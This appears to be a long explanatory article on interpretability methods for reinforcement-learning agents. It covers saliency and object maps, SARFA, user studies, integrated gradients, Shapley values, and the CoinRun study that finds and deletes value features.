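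The researchers then surveyed 31 students, who watched an overfit agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some may have changed their minds because they watched twice. But their comments suggest that the maps were the main reason, since those who switched generally said that the overfit agent relied on "the green dots". Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of students thought the overfit agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards the same share named the hint pixels. Eight students still preferred the overfit agent.

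### Removing whole objects

A blur covers a patch of fixed size, which may contain half an enemy or three pellets. The object maps of Li and colleagues avoid this by painting over one whole object at a time. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, define an object's score as:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Here a is the chosen action and s_o is the screen without the object. If Q is 4.0 and painting over a pellet lowers it to 3.4, the pellet is a "good" object with a score of +0.6. If painting over a ghost instead raises Q to 4.6, the ghost is a "bad" object with a score of −0.6. With the squared score, both would get 0.18.

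The method first has to find the objects. Li and colleagues used template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the screen and looks for matches. They tested it on 100 labelled screens from each of five games. Every match was correct, but template matching missed between 4% and 12% of the objects, depending on the game. Missed objects can't appear on the map.

In *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Sundar (2018) replaces the templates with an algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels into objects. A second algorithm fills the hole left by each deleted object with the surrounding colours. Sundar also subtracts in the opposite order, so an object that supports the action gets a negative score and appears darker on the map. Comparing object maps from different papers therefore requires knowing which order each paper uses.

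Object maps can suggest why an agent made a mistake. Li and colleagues compared an ordinary Double DQN with one that also received extra input channels marking each type of object. On 1,000 screens from a human's game of Ms. Pacman, the two networks chose the same action 98% of the time. In one of the exceptions, Pac-Man was just to the right of a ghost. The ordinary network chose left, towards the ghost, and its map highlighted a pellet on the far side but not the ghost. The other network chose right, and its map highlighted the ghost. The ordinary network apparently predicted much the same return for going left whether or not the ghost was there.

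An object's influence on the agent can also change during a game. In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating blocks of ice to build an igloo. Sundar found that uncollected blocks strongly supported the agent's decisions to jump early on, but had very little influence once the igloo was complete and the agent was heading for it.

An object's score for one action can differ from its effect on the value of the situation, which for a DQN is the highest Q. Suppose that going left has a Q of 4.0 and going right has a Q of 3.8. Removing a pellet on the left lowers the Q of going left to 3.4 and doesn't change the Q of going right. The pellet's score w for going left is 0.6, but the highest Q falls by only 0.2, from 4.0 to 3.8. Explaining the value therefore requires comparing the highest Q with and without the object.

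### Scores for a single action

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) developed SARFA, a method for explaining why an agent chose a particular action. They argue that earlier maps highlight too much. In one of their chess positions, Stockfish moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move much worse, so the scores based on V and Q both highlight it. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the policy, so the actor's score highlights the pawn, although it has nothing to do with the move to b6.

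SARFA starts by converting the Q values into shares with a softmax. The chosen action â gets:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

If s′ is the position after removing a piece, the chosen action's share falls by Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). Puri and colleagues call this part "specificity". Δp is zero if every Q changes by the same amount.

The second part, relevance, checks whether the change affects the other actions. It computes shares among those actions alone, before and after the removal, and measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D. The final score combines the two parts:

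K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. The following toy example has three possible moves, and the agent chooses the first. V is the highest Q.

| Piece removed | Q values | ½(change in V)² | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 3 | – | – |
| White queen | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| White knight | 2.5, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Black pawn | 4, 5, 3 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

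The queen has the highest value score and a SARFA score of zero. Both are correct, because the value score measures how much the queen contributes to the position's predicted value of 4, while the SARFA score measures how much it contributes to the agent's preference for the first move. Puri and colleagues treat the highlighted queen as a flaw, which it is when explaining a move. But SARFA would omit the most important piece on the board from an explanation of the value prediction.

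The pawn example shows that the second part of the formula can have little effect. Removing the pawn changes only the value of another move, so the pawn should have a low score. But its D is 0.33, which makes K about 0.75 and lowers the score only from 0.50 to 0.46. The correction would be stronger if the Q values were further apart, so the score depends on the scale of the rewards.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge two limitations that also affect the blur and object maps. Removing things can't show the importance of something absent, such as an empty square that a piece needs to pass through. The methods also change one thing at a time. If either of two bunkers alone protects the player as well as both together, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero.

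They also tested whether the maps help people solve chess puzzles. Forty players with ratings between 1600 and 2000 each received 15 puzzles, some with a map and some without. The players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, in an average of 67 seconds, and 56.7% without a map, in an average of 78 seconds. The results for the object method are unclear, because the paper's text describes it as slightly better than no map, but the table gives an accuracy of only 24.6%.

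It makes sense that SARFA helped the players, since a map of the pieces behind the correct move is a strong hint, but this doesn't show that they understood Stockfish any better.

### Predicting the next move

Other experiments tested whether people understand an agent better after seeing saliency maps. Participants answered questions about the agent's actions, strategy or goal, but none had to predict how its value estimate would change. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence of how well saliency maps explain value predictions.

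Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people for two tasks with object maps from Ms. Pacman. In the first, participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three maps came from it. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. So the maps contain information that people can connect to the game.

In the second task, participants watched a clip and predicted Pac-Man's next move. Half then saw three screenshots and the other half the three matching object maps. The screenshot group was right 56.5% of the time and the map group 58.0%, which was not a significant difference. However, the maps did not show the walls or what each object was, so the map group lacked useful information. The experiment did not test what happens when people have both the screen and the map.

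The averages don't show how much the results varied between situations. In one test, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to go down. A map may help most when the agent doesn't do what a person would. But the screenshot group did better in another test, and it would be hard to know in advance whether a map would help.

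### Maps for separate kinds of reward

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, combined saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits a value prediction by the source of the reward. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects at each turn. Six networks each predict one kind of future reward or penalty, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and the agent adds up the predictions:

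Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Participants could see these parts as bars. Suppose attacking a fort has predicted rewards of 120 for damage to enemies and −50 for damage to friends, while attacking a tank has 90 and −5. The totals are 70 and 85, and the bars show that the agent avoids the fort because of the expected harm to friends.

The saliency maps showed what affected each bar. To make them, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of an object at a time instead of blurring pixels. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, changed an object's size, swapped a city for a fort or altered an object's health by 30%. A map could therefore show that an object's health affected the prediction while its size did not. Blurring can't separate those two effects.

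The 124 participants had no background in AI. They were divided into four groups, which saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. At each of 14 turns they predicted the agent's move, then saw the actual move and any explanation assigned to their group. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but the effect of seeing the maps was not quite significant (p = 0.086).

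The two explanations also helped people notice different things. The agent wrongly predicted large penalties for hurting friendly units even when it was attacking enemies, although after training it appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. The error came from the learning algorithm, SARSA, which learns the value of the policy that the agent follows during training, including its random moves. Some of those moves hit friendly units, and the predictions still included the resulting penalties after training, when the random moves had stopped.

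All eight participants who noticed this error had seen the bars. A saliency map alone was unlikely to reveal it, because the map shows which objects affect a prediction, not whether the prediction is too low. The maps did seem to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

None of the groups got better at predicting the agent's moves over the 14 turns. In three turns, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The tutorial may not have helped either. It described a saliency map as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", but the maps showed how much each change affected a predicted reward.

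### Maps added to summaries of play

A saliency map explains one moment, so its usefulness may depend on which moments people see. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested this with 133 people and three Pacman agents in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021). One agent trained on the ordinary score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

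Participants watched short video summaries of the agents' play. Some summaries showed randomly chosen moments. Others used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied moments where the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values is large. Half of the participants for each kind of summary also saw saliency maps, which were made with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than blurring.

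In one task, participants chose which of two agents should play on their behalf. The percentages of correct choices were:

| Summary | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

Without maps, choosing better moments made a significant difference (p = 0.014). Adding maps to the random moments may have helped (p = 0.062), but adding them to the better moments made almost no difference.

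In the other task, participants described each agent's strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, the maps raised the average description score from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people realised that the agents relied on the area around Pacman. The maps did not help people pick the right objects. With summaries made of random moments, the score for this dropped from 1.5 to 0.73. The researchers tested only for improvement, so they don't report whether the drop was significant.

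Neither of the two positive results is strong evidence. The study reports nine tests of adding saliency maps, and even if the maps had no effect, about one of the nine would have a p-value below 0.1 by chance. Participants also made little use of the maps, and fewer than a third of the reasons they gave mentioned the highlighting. In the pilot studies, one agent's highlights were widely spread because it had not yet learned what was important, but some people took this as a sign of a good agent that considers more information.

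### Identifying the agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify the reward an agent had trained on. Four Ms. Pacman agents were each trained with a different reward, for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw explanations of single moments and picked the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

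| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

With SARFA maps, people did no better than guessing, and for every goal the most popular answer was wrong. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, for example, most often people answered that it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from the parts a network uses. The test was also hard for SARFA because it explains a single choice of action, not the long-term reward the agent predicts. A map of the critic might do better, but the study didn't include one.

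Participants were often too confident, and how well they said they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. A saliency map that people find clear may therefore still mislead them.

The predicted rewards are the closest of the four explanations to a value prediction because they split the expected return over time. People who saw them identified the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but their accuracy was close to chance for the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone.

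## Splitting a value prediction into contributions that add up

Suppose that a critic estimates the chance of finishing a level from two inputs. x₁ is 1 if the coin is visible, x₂ is 1 if the long wall at the end of the level is visible, and the prediction is:

V = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

When the coin and the wall are both visible, V is 1. The gradient is zero because the sum is well above the limit of 1, so a tiny change in either input doesn't change V. Deleting only the coin or only the wall also leaves V at 1. Gradient maps and maps made by deleting one object at a time would therefore both be blank, even though deleting both objects would lower V to 0.

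Additive methods avoid this by fixing the total in advance. They choose a baseline x′, here (0, 0), and divide the whole difference V(x) − V(x′) among the inputs. In this example the difference is 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradient along the way:

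IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, each point on the line is (α, α), so V = min(1, 2α). Both derivatives are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Each integral is 0.5, so the coin and the wall each get a share of 0.5.

To prove that the shares always add up, let g(α) = V(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the value at each point on the line. By the chain rule:

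g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂V/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the shares. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is V(x) − V(x′). Therefore:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = V(x) − V(x′)

This property is called completeness. The derivative doesn't exist at the corner where α = 0.5, but a single point doesn't affect the integral.

In practice, a program averages the gradient over a few points on the line, which takes one backward pass per point. The shares then add up only approximately. With ten points from 0.1 to 1, and a derivative of 0 at the corner, the coin and the wall would get 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 of the value unassigned. Comparing the sum of the shares with V(x) − V(x′) reveals this kind of error.

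The shares also depend only on the function the network computes, not on how its layers compute it, a property called implementation invariance. Layer-wise relevance propagation also divides up the output, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows that it can give different shares for two networks that always give identical outputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the property by arguing that shares should not carry information about a network's architecture. This is reasonable for measuring how much each pixel matters, but it also means that pixel shares can't distinguish two critics that compute the same values in different ways.

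### Good news and bad news in a hidden layer

Dividing the value among hidden activations does reveal something about the route. The interpretability study of a CoinRun agent did this by splitting the network in two. The first part, A, computes a hidden layer's activations from the screen, and the second part, F, computes the value from those activations, so V(x) = F(A(x)). The line runs from all-zero activations to A(x):

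attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Each activation gets one share, and the shares add up to V(x) − F(0). A convolutional layer has one activation for each filter at each position, so each share corresponds to one filter and an approximate location on the screen. The researchers approximated the integral with ten points.

They called positive shares "good news" and negative shares "bad news". In CoinRun, good news is anything that raises the critic's estimate of the chance of reaching the coin. For example, if F(0) is 0.80 and V is 0.95, a coin with a share of +0.20 and a buzzsaw with a share of −0.05 would account for the difference. The word "news" is slightly misleading because the comparison is with a layer of zeros, not with the previous frame, so an enemy that has been on the screen for 100 steps can still be bad news at every step.

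Zero is a more natural baseline here than a black screen because, after a ReLU, a zero activation usually means that a filter has not detected its pattern. The researchers also found that F(0) was of the same order as the average value prediction, so the baseline did not produce an extreme value.

If the hidden layer is the last one and the output is linear, the gradient is constant, so each unit's share is wᵢhᵢ, its term in the weighted sum. Integrated gradients extend this division to earlier layers, where filters are more likely to correspond to objects such as coins and buzzsaws.

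### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two parties together have a majority, but no single party does. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit, despite the difference in seats.

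To explain a value prediction, the inputs become the players. Let v(C) be the value when only the inputs in the set C are known. The Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|!(n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of inputs that excludes i, and n is the number of inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of C come before i.

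In the coin and wall example, suppose unknown inputs are set to 0. Whichever input comes first raises V from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

The two methods can disagree when the inputs are unequal. If the wall is only half visible, so that x₂ = 0.5, V is still 1. Integrated gradients give the coin 0.67 and the wall 0.33, while Shapley values give them 0.75 and 0.25. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the properties behind such differences. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the shares are proportional to the inputs. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy demand monotonicity: if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it never lowers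 that input's share. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists five properties for each method, and the two lists differ only in these properties.

Integrated gradients can violate demand monotonicity. Suppose V = min(x₁, x₂) and x₂ = 1. Raising x₁ from 0.5 to 2 raises V from 0.5 to 1, but x₁'s share falls from 0.5 to 0 because x₂ is now the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline. With Shapley values, x₁'s share rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

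Shapley values are often recommended because they are the only shares that satisfy four axioms. The shares must add up, an input that never changes v must get a share of zero, inputs with equal effects must get equal shares, and the shares for a weighted sum of games must be the weighted sum of the shares for each game. However, the proof takes v as given, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that there are several ways to define the value when some inputs are unknown, which can give very different shares.

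### Explaining the prediction, the behaviour and the return

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, worked out what these shares mean for an agent. Earlier studies had applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to the value functions of agents that controlled power systems, without examining what the results explained.

In their approach, v(C) is the average prediction over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features:

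v(C) = E[V(S) | S_C = s_C]

One of their examples is a grid with two columns and three rows, in which the whole top row is the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and there is no discounting. Going north is worth 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row. If neither coordinate of the bottom-left square is known, the average value of going north is 8.5. Learning the row lowers it to 8, whether or not the column is known, and learning the column changes nothing, so the row gets a share of −0.5 and the column gets 0.

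The 2023 paper presents this −0.5 as a problem. North is the best action everywhere, so an agent that couldn't see its row would still earn 8, and the row contributes nothing to performance. But −0.5 is a good explanation of the prediction, which is 8 instead of the average 8.5 because the agent is in the bottom row. In their 2025 extension, Beechey and colleagues treat the prediction as worth explaining in its own right. They use the same Shapley formula for three targets and change only v(C):

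| What is explained | v(C) |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Average value prediction over the matching states |
| Behaviour | Average probability of the action over the matching states |
| Return | Expected return if the agent uses those average probabilities in this state and its normal policy elsewhere |

The three explanations can differ sharply. In tic-tac-toe, an optimal agent always draws against an optimal opponent, so the correct value is 0 in every position. When the agent has to block a winning move, all nine squares therefore get a 0 share of the prediction. The opponent's two marks get the largest shares of the return, because the agent might not block without seeing them.

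In a small version of Mastermind, the agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made from A and B, and each wrong guess gives a reward of -1. Suppose it guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. This clue contributes positively to the agent's behaviour and to the return, since it helps the agent choose a good guess. It contributes negatively to the prediction, because the alternative clue, that no letters were right, would have left BB as the only possible code.

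A dice game shows how a prediction can look ordinary because two opposite contributions nearly cancel. The agent may re-roll either of two dice, both or neither. After each turn there is a 50% chance that the game ends, and the agent earns 1 if the dice then total at least 10. For a 3 and a 6, the value is 0.67, close to the average of 0.66. The 3 contributes −0.22 and the 6 contributes +0.23. In every state of this game, a die's contribution is negative exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

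This match may not hold in other games. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values measure statistical contributions and don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning. These examples also use optimal values for small games, so they don't show how the method handles a deep network's errors.

### Information a feature carries and information the network uses

With this definition of v(C), a feature can get a share for the information it carries even if the network doesn't use it. In the road-sign example, the car passes two signs. One points right and shows 10 miles, with a value of 8, and the other points left and shows 2 miles, with a value of 9. At the first sign, the distance and the direction each get −0.25 because either is enough to identify the sign, and they would get the same shares if the critic used only the distance.

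Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten variables, but the conditional method gave non-zero shares to the other seven as well. They also showed that if every feature value in a case is unique in the data, all the features get equal shares, because any one of them identifies the case. This could easily happen with a robot, whose joint angles almost never repeat exactly.

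The alternative is to replace unknown features with baseline values, or with values drawn from other states regardless of the known features. An input that the network ignores then always gets a contribution of 0, but the network may have to evaluate impossible combinations, such as a sign that points right and shows 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method for this reason, and add that trained networks rarely ignore an input completely.

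The choice of method should depend on the question. The conditional method shows which features of a state are associated with a high or low prediction. Replacing inputs is better for finding out what the network uses because it measures how the network responds, even though it creates impossible combinations of inputs.

### The cost of trying every combination

With n features, there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, and each conditional average may involve every state. The largest example that Beechey and colleagues calculated, a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper, has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which gives 65,536 sets and up to 11 billion terms. They describe this as near the limit for an exact calculation. For the 28,224 inputs of an Atari network, the number of sets would have about 8,500 digits. Integrated gradients need only one backward pass for each point on the line, regardless of the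 number of inputs.

The 2023 paper suggests grouping features to reduce the computation. Treating eight objects on a screen as the features, for instance, would leave only 256 sets. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train one network to estimate v(C) from states with some features hidden, and another to estimate the Shapley values. If the estimated shares don't add up to the right total, the method spreads the difference evenly over the features, so a correct total isn't evidence that the individual shares are accurate.

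In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact answers fell below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training still settled after roughly a million updates for each network, but nobody can check the resulting contributions against exact values. These runs explained the agent's behaviour, not its value predictions.

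Another experiment did explain a DQN's value predictions, while the DQN was still learning the small version of the game. If the explaining networks were updated only once or twice for each update of the agent, their explanations became much less accurate when the agent suddenly improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

### Different baselines give different shares

The coin and wall example has V = 1 throughout, but the shares depend on the baseline:

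| Baseline | V at the baseline | Integrated gradients (coin, wall) | Shapley values (coin, wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In every row, the contributions add up exactly to the difference in value between the two screens. The last row compares the screen with one that shows the coin but not the wall. Both have a value of 1, so the difference is zero and so are the contributions. These zeros do not mean that the critic ignores the coin and the wall.

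A black screen is a common baseline for pixels, but it always gives black pixels a share of 0, as gradient times input does. Averaging over the states that the agent visits avoids an artificial screen, but Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's shares in the prediction then average to zero over those states. To rank features across a whole game, one would have to average the absolute values of the shares.

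Mathematical proofs don't settle the choice either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, and notes that each proof fixes the path and the class of methods in advance. The straight-line path used by integrated gradients is open to question, since it passes through faded screens or scaled-down activations that may never occur during play.

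An input's share also doesn't show how the prediction would change if that input were removed. With the (0, 0) baseline, the coin's share is 0.5, but deleting the coin doesn't change the prediction as long as the wall remains. This problem also occurs outside toy examples, and an impossibility theorem makes it precise for a broad class of additive methods.

### Unexpected signs from correlated features

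In the CoinRun study, value shares usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. But in one frame, the filter that detected buzzsaws had a positive share at one position and a negative share right next to it. The researchers' best guess was that correlated features caused this.

In their toy example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. If the coin and wall always appear together, both networks make the same predictions, so training does not favour either one.

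With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients would give the wall +1 in the first network and −1 in the second. Both numbers correctly describe what the networks compute, but the −1 is not evidence that the second network has learned that walls are dangerous. The conditional Shapley method would give the coin and the wall equal positive shares in both networks. Those shares look more sensible, but they hide a difference that would matter on a screen that showed the coin without the wall, where the first network would add 1 point and the second would add 3.

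## Finding and editing the features behind a value function

Integrated gradients split a CoinRun value prediction into thousands of contributions, one for each filter at each position in a hidden layer. The interpretability study of the CoinRun agent combined these contributions into a few features, such as one for coins and one for buzzsaws. It then deleted some features from the network to test whether the agent still avoided the corresponding objects.

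### From thousands of shares to a few features

After about 2 billion steps of training with PPO, the agent failed only about 1 in 200 levels. Its network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, followed by an output layer with one output for the value and nine for the policy. The researchers studied the third convolutional layer, which has 32 filters, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the others. This was partly because they had reduced the standard network from 12 convolutional layers to five, which concentrated the object detectors in a single layer. The method may work less well on networks that haven't been simplified.

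The researchers sampled a few thousand screens and calculated the value shares for each one. These form a table X with a row for every position on every screen and a column for every filter. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones:

X ≈ UD

Each row of D is a feature, a fixed mixture of the 32 filters, and each row of U gives the amount of each feature at one position. No number in U or D is negative. Suppose there are three filters and two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.1). A position with shares of (0.02, 0.10, 0.01) then contains 0.02 of the first feature and 0.10 of the second.

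NMF can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers put the negative shares in separate rows with their signs reversed. They also tried factorising the activations, but a filter can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the value. Factorising the value shares usually picked out more important features.

To find out what a feature detects, the researchers displayed the patches from the screens and positions where it was most active. They then labelled the features by hand, using labels such as "coin" and "enemy moving left". Some labels were less certain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

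A feature can also detect unrelated things in different places. When the researchers searched for the strongest examples at each position separately, they found that one feature responded to coins and, when the character was moving right at full speed, to the corner square that shows horizontal speed. They could easily have missed the second response if they had chosen patches only by overall strength.

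### Objects that the network misread

The researchers displayed the features as coloured circles over each frame of an episode. To find frames where the value might be wrong, they used generalised advantage estimation, which compares each prediction with what happened next:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

They set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95. If the value jumps from 0.95 to 0.98 for one step and then returns to 0.95, δ is about −0.03 at the jump, which makes the estimate unusually low there. An extreme estimate can also mean that the prediction was reasonable and something unlikely happened, so someone still has to look at the frame.

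One such frame was the brief rise from 95% to 98%, when the network mistook a curved background shape for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, like the coin at the end of a level. In another frame, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the agent's character for a buzzsaw when it was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but it had a smaller effect.

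The second diagnosis is less certain. Most features in that frame had large positive and negative shares of the attribution at the same time, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. In unusual frames, a significant part of the attribution also often lay outside all the features. Redrawing the character in another colour and rerunning the network would test the diagnosis more directly.

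Other failures happened because information was missing from the screen. In one level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so the agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

### Deleting a feature from the network

A feature's label could be wrong even if the coloured circles look convincing. The researchers tested two of the labels by editing the network's weights. If v is the feature's row in D, the edit uses the matrix:

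P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

Multiplying the activations a at one position by P gives:

Pa = a − v(v·a)/‖v‖²

The subtracted term is the part of a that lies along v, so Pa has no component in that direction. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (1, 2), then v·a = 2.2 and Pa = (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to v. The researchers built P into the weights of the next convolutional layer, which removes the feature from that layer's input on every screen. Most features consisted almost entirely of one filter, so the edit did little more than disconnect that filter from the next layer.

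They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature deleted | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature deleted | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

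Deleting the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common without increasing other kinds of failure. If the edit had damaged the network in general, all kinds of failure should have increased. Deleting the feature for left-moving enemies also caused some collisions with right-moving ones, probably because enemies can turn around.

Breaking the failures down by cause is important, as a study of robot controllers shows. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which describe each latent state using a few features from a large set, and set selected features to zero while the robot worked. The success rate dropped, but for many top-ranked features it dropped almost as much on other tasks as on the tasks they were supposed to matter for. An overall success rate would have made these features look more specific than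 they were.

The last row of the CoinRun table shows how often the agent hits buzzsaws when it can't see them. Deleting the feature increased hits by only about 39% as much as hiding the buzzsaws did. The researchers repeated the edit but could not get past about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so this feature's shares don't give the full effect of a buzzsaw on the value.

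The test also measured the actor's behaviour, although the features came from the critic's value. The actor and critic share the edited layer, so deleting a feature removes it from both. A direct test of the value explanation would compare the critic's predictions for screens with buzzsaws before and after the edit.

### The diversity hypothesis

The layer with the clearest features detects objects, and CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. The game has only a few visual patterns, however, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours. These observations led to the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. The reasoning is that a feature has to be general to be interpretable, and a network that can succeed by memorising does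 not need to learn general features.

They tested this by training two agents on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then scored eight features per agent, based on whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
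| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels. One such agent's predicted value rose smoothly through each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The agent had apparently memorised how many steps remained. Its predictions on those levels may have been accurate, but coins and enemies would not explain them.

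The trend is clear, but the scores are noisy. The four scores at 100 training levels ranged from 3.75% to 52.5%. The researchers did not know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the value curve. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

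The scoring rule also measures both whether people can understand a feature and whether the network uses sensible information. A feature counted as less interpretable if it focused on the background, because the background should not affect the value. A network that reliably used one background tree to count the remaining steps could therefore be easy to understand and still score badly.

### Synthesising screens with a high or low value

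The example patches come from screens that the agent has seen. Another approach is to create an image from scratch by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase a hidden unit's activation h:

x ← x + η∇h(x)

Gradient ascent with a small step size η produces recognisable patterns for image classifiers, but for the CoinRun network it gave only featureless clouds of colour beyond the first layer. The researchers tried larger and smaller random shifts of the image between steps, a penalty on extreme colours, and retraining the agent with randomly generated sprites, but none of these noticeably helped.

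Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can recognise a coin from a small arrangement of pixels, which works on real game screens. But gradient ascent searches all possible images, most of which look nothing like the game, and the network responds to those unpredictably.

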